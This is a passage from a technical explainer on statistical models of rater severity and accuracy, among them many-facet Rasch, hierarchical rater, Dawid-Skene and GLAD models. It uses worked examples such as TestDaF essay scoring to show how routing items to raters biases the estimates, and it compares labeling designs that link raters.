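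The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes, applies the model to essays from TestDaF, a test of German for foreign students. Raters gave scores from 2 to 5, and the estimated thresholds were −3.60, −0.10 and 3.70. For an essay of quality 1.0 and an average rater and criterion, the log-odds are therefore 4.60 for a 3 over a 2, 1.10 for a 4 over a 3, and −2.70 for a 5 over a 4. Only one set of four probabilities has these odds and adds up to 100%. The next table shows it, with the same calculation for the harshest and the most lenient rater in the study:

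| Severity of the rater | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 8% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| −2.24 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 38% |

### Fitting the model

The model needs constraints before it can be fitted, because adding the same constant to every quality and every severity leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. The TestDaF analysis makes the severities average zero, the criteria average zero, and the thresholds sum to zero. *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment* (Eckes, 2020) instead sets an expert's severity to zero, so every other rater's severity is measured relative to the expert's.

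Linacre's program Facets uses joint maximum likelihood, which estimates item qualities, rater severities, criterion strictnesses and thresholds together. It starts from rough values and predicts every rating. If a rater gave fewer points in total than predicted, the program raises that rater's severity, and it adjusts the items, criteria and thresholds in the same way. It repeats this until the predicted totals match the real ones. It uses only existing ratings, so nobody has to fill in the missing ones.

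This method works poorly when each item has few ratings. An item that gets the top score from every rater has no finite quality estimate, because a higher estimate would always fit the scores better, and the same problem occurs in reverse when every score is the lowest. In the TestDaF data, nine examinees had the top score on every criterion and nine had the bottom score. When each item gets only two approve-or-reject ratings, every item on which the raters agree has no finite estimate.

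Joint estimation also overstates the difference in severity when two raters label each item. Suppose A has a severity of 0.5 and B of −0.5. When only one of them approves an item, the odds that it was B are e^(s(A) − s(B)), or 2.72 to 1, because the item's quality cancels out. B is therefore the approver in 73% of disagreements. Conditional likelihood uses only this comparison and recovers the true gap of 1. Joint estimation also estimates the quality of each disputed item, which it places halfway between the two severities. The estimated gap must then be 2 to reproduce the 73%. Labeling more items with two raters each doesn't remove this bias, but using more raters per item reduces it.

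Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the bias because it doesn't estimate each item's quality separately, but the distribution it assumes has to suit the routing.

Bayesian fitting puts a distribution, called a prior, on the other unknowns too. The computer draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given both the priors and the ratings, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each item's quality and each rater's initial severity a bell-curve prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rater's severity in each later session then has a prior centered on its value in the session before. Such priors make the estimates more stable when data are scarce, and they have less influence as ratings accumulate. They can't replace shared items, because if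 two groups of raters have no items in common, the estimated gap between the groups depends on the prior alone.

### Eighteen raters and 307 essays

The TestDaF raters were all specialists in German as a foreign language, and the test's organizers had trained and monitored them. In the October 2001 examination, 18 of them scored 307 essays, one per examinee. Two raters independently scored each essay for overall impression, treatment of the task, and language. Rater 06 scored two essays drawn at random from the workload of each of the other 17 raters. Without that rater, the design would have split into three components.

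The estimated severities ran from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. This spread of 4.64 logits is almost a third of the 14.93-logit spread between the strongest and weakest examinees. The standard errors were between 0.15 and 0.30, so chance can't explain most of the differences in severity.

Raw averages would have hidden some of the differences in severity. Rater 14's scores averaged 3.45 and Rater 10's averaged 3.48, which makes the two look equally strict. The model estimates Rater 14's severity at 1.83 logits and Rater 10's at −1.02. Rater 14 scored better-than-average essays harshly, while Rater 10 scored worse-than-average essays generously. On essays of average quality, Rater 14's scores would average about 3.15 and Rater 10's about 3.94.

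Agreement between raters was just as misleading. Raters 13 and 16, the two harshest in the study, gave the same final level to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, the second-highest rate among 14 pairs. They agreed so often partly because they were similarly harsh.

The analysis corrects an examinee's result by calculating a fair score, the average score the essay would get from a rater of average severity on a criterion of average strictness. Examinee 111 was assigned two severe raters, 13 and 16. The six scores averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The model estimated the examinee's proficiency at 5.38 logits. With severity and strictness set to zero, that gives an 84% chance of a 5 and a 16% chance of a 4, so the fair score is 4.84 and the level becomes 5. Examinee 213 also got Rater 13, but the other rater was the very lenient Rater 03. The levels these two raters assigned were two apart,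 but their errors nearly canceled, with a raw average of 3.83 and a fair score of 3.88.

Across the whole group, fair scores would have moved 53 examinees (17.3%) by one level, 41 down and 12 up. Nobody knows the true levels, so we can't count these as 53 corrected mistakes. Examinee 111's estimate has a standard error of 0.81 and lies only two standard errors above the boundary between levels 4 and 5. The comparison of raters is also weak for Raters 02 and 04, who scored essays only with each other. Their place on the scale depends on the four of their essays that Rater 06 rescored. The fair scores are fair only relative to these 18 raters, so if all of them were too harsh, the fair scores would be too low as well.

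Severity changed fewer outcomes in the British examination for physicians. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* attributes 12% of the variance from the model's main effects to examiners and 87% to candidates. After adjustment, 2.6% of candidates would have passed instead of failing, and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing. Each candidate had 14 marks from ten examiners, which gave harsh and lenient marks more chance to cancel out, and a result could change only by crossing the pass mark.

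That examination also had some routing. Candidates at centers outside the UK often had a lower pass rate, and the UK examiners who traveled there were the most experienced, so their average marks could have been low because of the candidates they saw. But two examiners always watched the same candidate do the same task, so the model could compare their marks directly. It still estimated that more experienced examiners were more severe.

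### Raters who avoid the ends of the scale

A single severity value can't describe central tendency, a rater's habit of rarely giving the lowest or highest score. To capture it, the model uses a separate threshold for each rater, t(r, k), instead of the shared threshold t(k).

A rater of average severity can look harsh on good essays and generous on bad ones if her outer thresholds are further apart than the shared ones. Suppose such a TestDaF rater has lowest and highest thresholds that are each two logits further out, at −5.60 and 5.70. If she is deciding between a 4 and a 5 for a very good essay of quality 4, she picks the 5 only 15% of the time, while a typical rater would pick it 57% of the time. If she is deciding between a 2 and a 3 for a very poor essay of quality −4, she picks the 3 in 83% of cases, compared with 40% for a typical rater.

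A rater who avoids extreme scores rates good essays too low and bad ones too high. If she sees the full range of essays, the two effects roughly cancel in her estimated severity, and we can see the pattern in her thresholds if the model estimates them separately for each rater. If a pipeline sends her only good items, she will look severe in a model with shared thresholds, and if it sends her only bad ones, she will look lenient. Separate thresholds may not help here, because she has to use a category fairly often before we can estimate where it starts. The Council of Europe chapter cites Linacre's rule of thumb of at least ten ratings per category, which with separate thresholds means ten from each rater. A specialist who sees only poor answers may never give that many top scores. Uto's model, which also has separate thresholds, would still produce an estimate for the top threshold, but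 that estimate would come mostly from the prior.

### Testing the fit, and why routing weakens the tests

After fitting the model, an analyst can check whether each rater behaves as it predicts. For every rating, let x be the score the rater gave, e the score the model expected, and w the variance the model expected around e. The standardized residual is

z = (x − e) / √w.

A rater's outfit is the average of z² over all the rater's scores, so it is sensitive to a few very surprising ones. Infit is the sum of (x − e)² divided by the sum of w, which gives more weight to ratings whose outcome was uncertain. Both should be close to 1. For the rater who approves an item with probability 82%, z² is 0.22 for an approval and 4.5 for a rejection, which average to 1 if the rater approves 82% of such items.

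Fit values well above 1 suggest an erratic rater. Values well below 1 mean the scores vary less than the model predicts, perhaps because of central tendency or because two raters conferred. Linacre accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, and other analysts prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. Infit in the TestDaF study ranged from 0.75 to 1.39, so most raters were consistent even though their severities differed widely.

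To look for a rater-by-type interaction, the analyst first fits the model without one and holds those estimates fixed. A new term for each combination of rater and type then measures how far the rater's scores on that type depart from the model's prediction. The analyst flags any combination whose term is more than about twice its standard error. In the TestDaF study, this test flagged 18.5% of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Many raters were harsher on one criterion and more lenient on another. The same test found no rater who treated men's and women's essays differently.

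These tests compare raters with each other, so they can't detect a bias that all raters share. Women's essays came out 0.66 logits better than men's, but the result would have looked the same if every rater had favored women equally. The chapter argues against such a shared bias with evidence from outside the ratings, citing earlier research in which women wrote slightly better on average. Similarly, if all raters mark down answers to hard questions, the model will estimate lower quality for those answers.

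The tests work best when every rater sees every type. Eckes had nine regular raters and one expert mark the answers of 200 examinees to 15 listening questions as right or wrong. The data included all 150 combinations of rater and question. Only four showed a significant interaction, and only one remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Rater 4 accepted 92 of 196 answers to one question, while the model predicted about 120. This rater's severity was 0.12 logits overall but 0.90 on that question.

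Now suppose Rater 4 had marked only that question. The model would have estimated a severity of about 0.90, predicted about 92 accepted answers, and found nothing unusual. In general, if a rater sees only hard items, the predictions depend on

s(r) + g(r, hard),

where g(r, hard) is the rater's extra severity on hard items. A severity of 1 with no extra harshness fits exactly as well as a severity of 0 with an extra harshness of 1. The residuals are the same in both cases, so infit and outfit can't tell them apart either. A rater who never sees easy items can't be shown to treat them differently.

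A few easy items aren't enough to test reliably whether a rater is equally severe on easy and hard items. Suppose a rater has labeled 400 hard items, approving half of them, and 10 easy items, approving about 80%. Even if we knew the quality of every item exactly, the standard error of the rater's severity would be 0.1 logits on the hard items and 0.8 on the easy ones. The rater's severity would have to differ by about 1.6 logits between the two types for an interaction test to have an even chance of detecting the difference. A non-significant result in a routed pipeline may therefore mean only that the rater labeled too few items of one type.

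Uto cites several studies in which some raters' severity drifted gradually as they worked. If a project also moves from easy to hard items and a rater sees only the current batch, we can't tell whether the rater's severity has drifted or the rater applies a different standard to hard items.

### Whether two ratings are independent evidence

Facets multiplies the probabilities of all the ratings together, as if each were independent evidence. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) object to this in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*. They consider students who each answer several questions, with several raters reading each answer. If a student misreads one question, every rater sees the same bad answer, so their ratings give much more information about the answer than about the student. But in the many-facet model, adding raters makes the estimate of the student's ability as precise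 as we like, even if the student answers no more questions.

If we want to know how good a chatbot is, ratings of ten answers are much more useful than ten ratings of one answer. Repeated ratings are more useful for estimating the quality of a single answer, but they still aren't independent if several raters believe the same confidently stated falsehood. Scores on different criteria can also overlap. Each TestDaF examinee had six scores, but they came from two raters reading one essay, so the standard errors of about 0.8 are probably too small.

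The hierarchical rater model adds a layer between the student and the ratings. Each answer has an ideal score ξ, the one it would get from a rater with no bias and perfect consistency. The student's ability and the question's difficulty determine how likely each ideal score is, through a Rasch-type model. Each rater then gives score k with a probability proportional to

exp(−(k − ξ − φ)² / (2ψ²)).

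Here φ is the rater's bias, which is negative for a severe rater, and ψ is the rater's inconsistency. One rater in the study had a bias of −0.07 and an inconsistency of 0.43. When the ideal score is 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the formula gives this rater an 87% chance of choosing it. Another rater, with a bias of −0.25 and an inconsistency of 0.72, has a 52% chance. Extra raters help us estimate the ideal score, but their ratings give no information about the student beyond that score.

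Patz and colleagues tested both models on simulated scores for 500 students, with five questions and three raters. The true variance of ability was 4. The many-facet model estimated 3.32 and the hierarchical model estimated 4.25, and only the hierarchical model's 95% interval included the true value. However, the hierarchical model had an advantage because the team had used it to generate the scores. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021), in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation*, also found that the hierarchical model beat a standard model with no rater terms, but they too had used the hierarchical model to generate their scores.

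The evidence from real data is more convincing. In a Florida mathematics test, 557 students answered 11 questions, and each answer received six ratings from a pool of 38 raters. On a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, the hierarchical model scored 35,198 and the many-facet model 55,667. The hierarchical model was also used to estimate five students' abilities from different numbers of questions and ratings. For one student, using 11 questions instead of three narrowed the 95% interval from 2.20 to 1.26 logits. Using six ratings per answer instead of two then widened it to 1.50, perhaps because the added raters disagreed about that student's work. For the other four, tripling the ratings changed the width by at most 0.25.

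The hierarchical model doesn't remove the problems of routing. It infers an answer's ideal score from the ratings, so the score is a consensus, and it will be wrong if every rater who saw the answer made the same mistake. The model also treats missing ratings as missing completely at random. Patz and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail when experts reread selected papers, because the existence of a second rating is then evidence about the quality of the first. Likewise, the existence of an escalated label is evidence about the quality of the label before it.

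### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is an older approach that asks how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. In the version that Patz and colleagues describe, let V(student) be the variance between students, V(answer) the variance between one student's answers, and V(rating) the variance between ratings of one answer. If each student gives J answers and R raters score each of them, the reliability of a student's average score is

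V(student) / (V(student) + V(answer)/J + V(rating)/(J × R)).

If all three variances are 1, one answer with two raters has a reliability of 0.40. Adding more raters cannot raise it above 0.50, but two answers with one rater each already reach 0.50. The theory is therefore useful for deciding how to spend a labeling budget, and it correctly handles the dependence between ratings of the same answer.

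Generalizability theory is less useful than the many-facet Rasch model for correcting individual labels, because it summarizes how much raters vary without estimating a severity for each rater that we could subtract. *Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) compared the two methods on simulated data in which only a small share of the raters scored each examinee. Both were informative about rating quality, but the many-facet model made central tendency and bias easier to detect. Generalizability theory's reliability formula also treats differences between raters as noise that averages out over many ratings. In a routed pipeline, the same raters keep getting the same kind of item, so their severity stays in the average for that kind however many ratings the team collects.

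## Estimating rater accuracy together with item difficulty

Raters differ in accuracy as well as severity, and accuracy is usually measured as the share of correct labels. Routing can distort this share so much that the more accurate rater has the lower one, as in the comparison of JEV with GPT-6.

Suppose an expert is right on 95% of easy items and 80% of hard ones, while a novice is right on 90% and 60%. The expert is better at both. The pipeline makes 90% of the expert's items hard, but only 10% of the novice's. Their overall accuracies are

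expert: 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 80% = 81.5%
novice: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87.0%

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If both raters had an even mix of items, the expert would score 87.5% and the novice 75%.

A dashboard that ranks raters by accuracy would put the novice first. A bonus for accuracy above 85% would go to the novice but not the expert. If a manager responded by giving the novice the expert's hard items, the error rate on those items would double from 20% to 40%.

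The reversal also affects how a team combines labels. A common method weights each vote by the log-odds that the rater is right, which is 1.48 for the expert (81.5% accuracy) and 1.90 for the novice (87%). When the two disagree, the method therefore chooses the novice's label. But if they make mistakes independently, the expert is right in 73% of their disagreements on hard yes-or-no items.

These calculations assume that someone knows the right answers. In most labeling projects nobody does, so the team has to estimate accuracy from how the raters agree and disagree.

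### Dawid and Skene's model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, which contains the probability of each label for each true class. For yes-or-no labels, two numbers are enough to specify the matrix. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the rater labels positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative items that the rater labels negative. A rater who says yes too readily has high sensitivity and low specificity.

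The method for fitting the model, called expectation-maximization or EM, works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the probability of each class for each item, such as the share of votes for it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each class is and to fill in every rater's confusion matrix. An item that is 70% likely to be positive counts as 0.7 of a positive and 0.3 of a negative.
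3. Use the matrices to recalculate the class probabilities for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses the formula

P(class c, given the labels) ∝ p(c) × π₁(c, y₁) × π₂(c, y₂) × …

where p(c) is how common class c is, and π₁(c, y₁) is the probability that rater 1 gives the label y₁ to an item of class c. Suppose that good and bad answers are equally common, one rater with 90% accuracy approves an answer, and two raters with 60% accuracy reject it. The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the answer is good and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is bad. The answer is therefore 80% likely to be good, despite the majority vote against it.

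Multiplying the probabilities assumes that raters' mistakes are independent given the true class. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. The method also needs enough raters per item. With yes-or-no labels, two raters can produce four label patterns, which give only three independent frequencies for estimating five unknowns (the share of positives and each rater's sensitivity and specificity). Adding a third rater raises both counts to seven.

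The model has no term for an item's difficulty. Its confusion matrix gives a rater's probability of giving each label to "an arbitrary item" of a class, as *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) puts it. Under routing, the matrix therefore also reflects the difficulty of the items the rater received. Even if enough other people labeled the same items to reveal nearly all the true classes, the model would still estimate the expert's accuracy at about 81.5% and the novice's at about 87%. Having the expert and the novice share a few items wouldn't fix this, because the model averages over everything each of them labeled. The analyst would have to compare them on the shared items alone, or give each rater one matrix for easy items and another for hard ones.

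Raters disagree mostly about difficult items, so the model underestimates the accuracy of the person who settles the disputes. Escalation would be ignorable if the dataset kept the earlier labels and all items in a class were equally difficult.

### GLAD

In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for every item. Their model, GLAD, is for yes-or-no labels and sets the log-odds that rater r labels item i correctly to

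a(r) × b(i).

Here a(r) is the rater's ability, and b(i) is positive and larger for easier items. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when b is 1 and 62% of the time when b is 0.25. On the hardest possible items, everyone is right half the time. A rater with zero ability is guessing, and one with negative ability tends to give the wrong answer.

EM can fit this model too, but step 2 has to search for the abilities and difficulties because no simple formula gives them. Whitehill and colleagues also put a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 on each ability and on the logarithm of each b.

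One simulation in the GLAD paper shows why difficulty matters even without routing. Fifty raters each labeled all 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Every rater was right on every easy image. On hard images, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the final labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4%, and majority voting 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but these error rates fit the reverse, about two good raters and 48 bad ones, because a majority vote with 48 good raters would almost never be wrong.

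Over all the images, the bad raters' accuracy was 77% and the good raters' was 97.5%. Weights based on these figures give a good rater three times as much influence as a bad one. On the hard images, where the votes conflict, a good rater should have 18 times as much influence. Including the easy images in the accuracy figures therefore gives the bad raters too much weight.

The gain on real data was smaller. Twenty crowd workers judged whether 160 photographs showed a smile of enjoyment or a social smile, and two certified experts supplied the reference labels. GLAD matched the experts on 78.12% of the photographs and majority voting matched them on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs.

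Multiplying ability by easiness also restricts how raters can differ. If one rater's log-odds are twice another's on one item, they must be twice as large on every item. In the opening example, the expert's log-odds are 1.3 times the novice's on easy items and 3.4 times on hard ones, so GLAD can't describe this pair well. The difference between their log-odds is more stable, at 0.75 on easy items and 0.98 on hard ones, which suggests subtracting difficulty from ability instead.

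### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, do this in a Bayesian model that keeps Dawid and Skene's sensitivity and specificity and adds three properties of the item. The probability of a correct label is

λ(i) + (1 − λ(i)) × σ(δ(i) × (a(r) − d(i))),

where σ turns log-odds into a probability, as in the reward-model formula. Each rater has two abilities: a(r) stands for sensitivity if the item is truly positive and for specificity if it is truly negative.

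A higher difficulty d(i) lowers every rater's chance of being right. If the other two item properties have no effect, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time at a difficulty of 0, 50% at 2 and 12% at 4. Because accuracy can fall below 50%, the model, unlike GLAD, allows for items that mislead most raters. The discrimination δ(i) controls how much ability matters on an item. It may be low for a blurred X-ray, on which good and poor raters do almost equally well. The guessing term λ(i) sets a minimum chance of being right. The model reduces to Dawid and Skene's when every difficulty and guessing term is 0 and every discrimination is 1.

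Models of this kind usually have a mirror-image solution in which every true class is reversed and the raters are mostly wrong. Han and colleagues exclude it by requiring each rater to be more likely to say yes to a positive item than to a negative one.

The researchers fitted 18 versions of the model to two datasets. In one, five dentists each rated about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay. In the other, nearly 200 crowd workers each rated some of about 3,000 sentence pairs for whether the first sentence implied the second. To check the fit, they simulated new datasets from each fitted model and compared the number of positive votes per rater and per item with the real counts. A p-value near zero means the model almost never produces counts like the real ones.

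| Model | X-rays, votes per rater | X-rays, votes per item | Sentences, votes per rater | Sentences, votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | 0.462 | < 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| With difficulty | 0.468 | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| With difficulty and discrimination | 0.046 | 0.289 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| With all three | 0.120 | 0.010 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

On the X-rays, Dawid and Skene's model reproduced how often each dentist said yes but not how the votes were spread over the X-rays. It predicted too little agreement among the dentists. To see why, suppose five raters are each right 80% of the time. If all items are equally difficult, all five will be right on 33% of them. If they are instead always right on half the items and right 60% of the time on the other half, all five will be right on 54%.

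This is good evidence against equal difficulty, but it doesn't show which model should replace Dawid and Skene's. Han and colleagues count all three models with difficulty as passing on the X-rays, though only the simplest passes both checks at the usual 5% threshold. No model fitted the votes per sentence pair well. Han and colleagues also tested how well each model predicted individual held-out ratings. Dawid and Skene's model did worse than the three others in the table on the X-rays but slightly better on the sentences. All these checks compare the models with the ratings, not with known diagnoses or answers.

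### How routing affects the models with difficulty

Adding a difficulty term doesn't by itself separate good raters from easy items. Suppose three experts label every hard item, three novices label every easy item, and the two groups have no items in common. In the model of Han and colleagues, we can then add the same constant to the experts' abilities and to the difficulty of their items without changing the probability of any label, as with severity in a nested design. In GLAD, we can likewise double the experts' abilities and halve b for all their items.

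The priors then determine the estimates. Han and colleagues give difficulties a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and abilities a wider prior with standard deviation 2. Each group has three raters but perhaps thousands of items. Shifting thousands of difficulties away from their prior mean lowers the prior probability far more than shifting a few abilities, so the model will estimate that the two sets of items are about equally difficult and attribute the difference in accuracy to the raters' abilities. If the experts are 80% accurate on hard items and the novices are 90% accurate on easy ones, their estimated abilities will be roughly 1.4 and 2.2, and the novices will again appear more able. GLAD's priors have the same effect.

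If the groups share items, the labels can correct this, but a single prior for all items still pulls the estimated difficulties of easy and hard items closer together, much as a single ability curve did in Eggen and Verhelst's simulation. A separate average difficulty for each recorded route would remove this bias. Han and colleagues describe how to add such information, for example by using a textbook's grade level to predict difficulty or a rater's occupation to predict ability, but they didn't test it. Without shared items, separate averages make things worse, because only the single prior was setting the constant.

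With escalation, the opposite choice is again appropriate, a single distribution for all items. If the dataset keeps the first labels, the model can use the disagreement among them to infer that the expert's items are hard.

### When an item's raters all make the same mistake

Routing by tier also often gives an item raters with the same training and gaps in knowledge. Suppose three crowd workers label every item yes or no. On 90% of the items, each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The other 10% are misleading, such as items about a popular medical myth, and all three workers get them wrong. Each worker's true accuracy is therefore 85.5%.

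If both classes are equally common and traps occur equally in each, Dawid and Skene's model fits these labels perfectly by giving every worker an accuracy of 95.5%. The labels don't reveal the traps, because three workers who agree on a wrong answer look the same as three who agree on a right one. When all three agree, the model puts the chance that they are right at 99.99%, but the true figure is 88.5%.

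If we add an expert who labels the same items and is always right, the expert disagrees with all three workers on every trap, and the model counts nearly all of these disagreements as the expert's mistakes. It estimates the expert's accuracy at about 90%, below the workers'. Sharing items across tiers is therefore not enough to get reliable accuracy estimates if one tier can outvote the other.

GLAD cannot represent a trap well, because raters still have a 50% chance of being right on its hardest items. It treats a unanimous wrong answer as a sign that the item was easy. The model of Han and colleagues does somewhat better, because a very difficult item can mislead everyone. Suppose three raters have a sensitivity and specificity of 2 on the log-odds scale, and difficulties follow the model's prior. If we ignore discrimination and guessing, the raters' average accuracy is about 84%, and a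 unanimous label has a 97.9% chance of being right. Under Dawid and Skene's model with the same average accuracy, the chance would be 99.4%. This difference is far too small to account for a trap rate of 10%.

This overconfidence carries over into training. Han and colleagues recommend training a classifier on each item's class probabilities instead of its most likely class, and in their simulations this gave more accurate classifiers. But when a trap's wrong class has a probability of 99.99%, training on the probabilities is hardly different from training on the wrong label.

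### Models of crowd labels in 2026

Researchers in educational testing have long used item response models, which include difficulty, discrimination and guessing, but usually with an answer key. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, tested how well these models work without a key. Their method starts from the majority vote, then alternates between estimating the raters' and items' properties and recalculating each item's class probabilities.

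The team compared six new versions with older methods on six datasets. Three versions spread a rater's mistakes evenly over the wrong classes, and three gave each rater a table of typical confusions, as Dawid and Skene do. The next table shows F1 scores against expert-confirmed reference labels, with the best new version in the last column.

| Dataset | Raters | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | Best item response model |
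|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike animals | 20 | 5.0 | 81.15 | 84.29 | 82.36 | 84.58 |
| Music genres | 44 | 4.2 | 69.35 | 77.14 | 78.75 | 79.56 |
| Film reviews | 203 | 5.6 | 88.91 | 91.51 | 91.75 | 91.84 |
| Sentence pairs | 164 | 10.0 | 91.67 | 92.91 | 92.64 | 93.05 |
| CIFAR-10H images | 2,571 | 51.4 | 99.25 | 99.29 | 99.24 | 99.28 |
| CIFAR-10N images | 747 | 3.0 | 91.16 | 90.79 | 91.17 | 91.51 |

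An item response model came first on four of the six datasets, but never by more than 0.4 points. Picking the best of six versions after seeing the results also makes the new models look better than they are. On the animal photographs, Dawid and Skene's model did almost as well without any difficulty term, probably because the main problem there was that people confused particular species.

To test the estimates of ability and difficulty, the team refitted each model with the true labels and correlated the two sets of estimates. Abilities matched well on every dataset except CIFAR-10N. Difficulties matched less consistently, and the guessing terms were the hardest to recover. This comparison can't detect confounding from routing, because both fits use the same assignments and priors. If hard items make a good rater look poor in one fit, they can do the same in the other, and the correlation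 will stay high.

Wullschleger and colleagues replaced the labels of up to half the raters with random ones, reduced the number of raters per item, and simulated data in which difficult items had less typical features. They didn't test non-random assignment, so an item's difficulty never influenced who labeled it. They warn that the models could underestimate the ability of raters who hold valid minority views.

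Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, examined that possibility by separating several sources of disagreement. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences, judging whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote explanations. Two months later, the same four people judged whether the pooled labels and explanations made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The design was crossed because all four labeled every item.

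The team counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. They modeled the log-odds of an error as a sum of effects for the item, the rater and the round. The effects had a standard deviation of 0.74 for items, 0.30 for raters and 0.22 for rounds. Items the team classed as ambiguous had nine times the odds of an error, but the team derived that classification from the labels, so the link is partly circular.

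Chew and colleagues then counted a label as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it. The standard deviation fell to 0.05 for items and rose to 1.19 for raters. Raters differed greatly in how often they rejected their own labels, but items barely differed in how often their labels were rejected. In a third analysis, of 7,710 judgments, some pairs of raters accepted each other's labels more often than their general strictness would explain. The team takes this as evidence that raters had stable, different readings of the sentences, but notes that shared habits or training could produce the same pattern. The estimates of how much raters vary are rough because there were only four raters.

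The team didn't test non-random assignment either, and they warn that item and rater effects can be confounded when few raters label the same items. In their first analysis, a typical rater's error rate on a typical item was about 18%. It would be 23% for a rater one standard deviation worse than average, and 32% for a typical rater whose items were all one standard deviation harder than average. If the typical rater shared no items with other raters, they would look worse than the less accurate rater.

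## Shared items and random assignment

A team can prevent most of these problems by planning, before labeling starts, to give raters on different routes some of the same items or to assign some items at random. Shared items require extra labels, and random assignment can send items to less suitable raters, so it helps to know how much overlap is enough.

### A budget for 10,000 items and 20 raters

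Suppose 20 raters have to label 10,000 items. At one label per item, each rater labels 500, and no item links any two raters.

In a crossed design, every rater labels every item. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* gives an example in which 12 judges rate three essays from each of 32 students, for a total of 1,152 ratings. A thinner plan keeps all the judges and students linked with 180 ratings. The thinnest uses 96, one per essay, and links the judges by sending each student's three essays to three different judges. A team comparing chatbots could copy this last plan at no extra cost by spreading each chatbot's answers over many raters. But if hard prompts still go only to specialists, the difficulty of those prompts stays confounded with the specialists' severity.

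A chain of overlap requires fewer ratings than full crossing. Each rater shares a few items with the next, and the last can share some with the first, forming a ring. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used such a ring. Each of its 99 raters scored four pieces of music, two shared with the previous rater and two with the next.

A linking set is a small group of items that all raters label, while every other item gets one label. The team can also draw a random sample of items and either give each one a second label from a randomly chosen rater, or skip the routing and assign each one to a single randomly chosen rater.

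The next table compares these designs under the additive model, where the noise in each score has a standard deviation of one point. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated difference in severity between two raters.

| Design | Extra labels | Labels per rater | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One routed label per item | 0 | 500 | No estimate possible |
| 1,000 items at random, one label each | 0 | 500 | 0.28 |
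| Linking set of 50 items | 950 | about 548 | 0.20 |
| Ring, 50 items shared with each neighbor | 1,000 | 550 | 0.19 for neighbors, 0.45 for opposite raters |
| Second label on 1,000 items, all pairs of raters equally often | 1,000 | 550 | 0.19 |
| Second label on every item, all pairs equally often | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| Full crossing | 190,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

With about 10% more labels, a team can detect a half-point difference between any two raters, unless those labels connect the raters in a ring, where each rater shares items only with two neighbors. Noise builds up along the links, so raters on opposite sides of a ring are hard to compare. In the dance-music study, such raters were 49 links apart, and each link consisted of two shared pieces. On a single rating scale with equal noise, the standard error of their difference would be about five times the standard deviation of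 the noise in one rating. Losing one rater also turns the ring into an open chain, and losing a second can split it in two.

Second labels spread evenly over all pairs are exactly as informative about severity as the same number of extra labels spent on a linking set. They also improve the final labels on 1,000 items instead of 50. A linking set, though, gives the team 20 opinions on each item, which makes it easier to see what the raters disagree about. The second rater has to come from the whole pool, because second labels from within the same tier leave the tiers disconnected. The items also have to be chosen at random, because picking those with low first scores makes the first raters look too harsh, as in escalation.

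The random share with one label per item needs no shared items. Each rater gets about 50 random items, so the raters' averages on those items are comparable. The standard error is larger because it includes differences between the items, whose standard deviation is assumed to be one point in the table. This option also lowers the quality of some labels. Suppose that half the items are hard and that four of the 20 raters are experts and 16 are novices. As in the last section, experts are 95% accurate on easy items and 80% on hard ones, while novices are 90% and 60% accurate. About 400 of the 1,000 random items will then be hard items labeled by a novice instead of an expert, which adds about 80 wrong labels. The experts will prevent about five errors on the easy items they label instead.

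### Why weak links give biased results

Labor economists have the same problem with wages. A firm's wages may be high because it pays generously or because it employs people who would earn well anywhere. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, explain the standard method, which predicts the logarithm of the wage as the sum of a worker effect and a firm effect. In labeling, the rater corresponds to the firm and the item to the worker, so an item labeled by two raters is like a worker who has changed firms.

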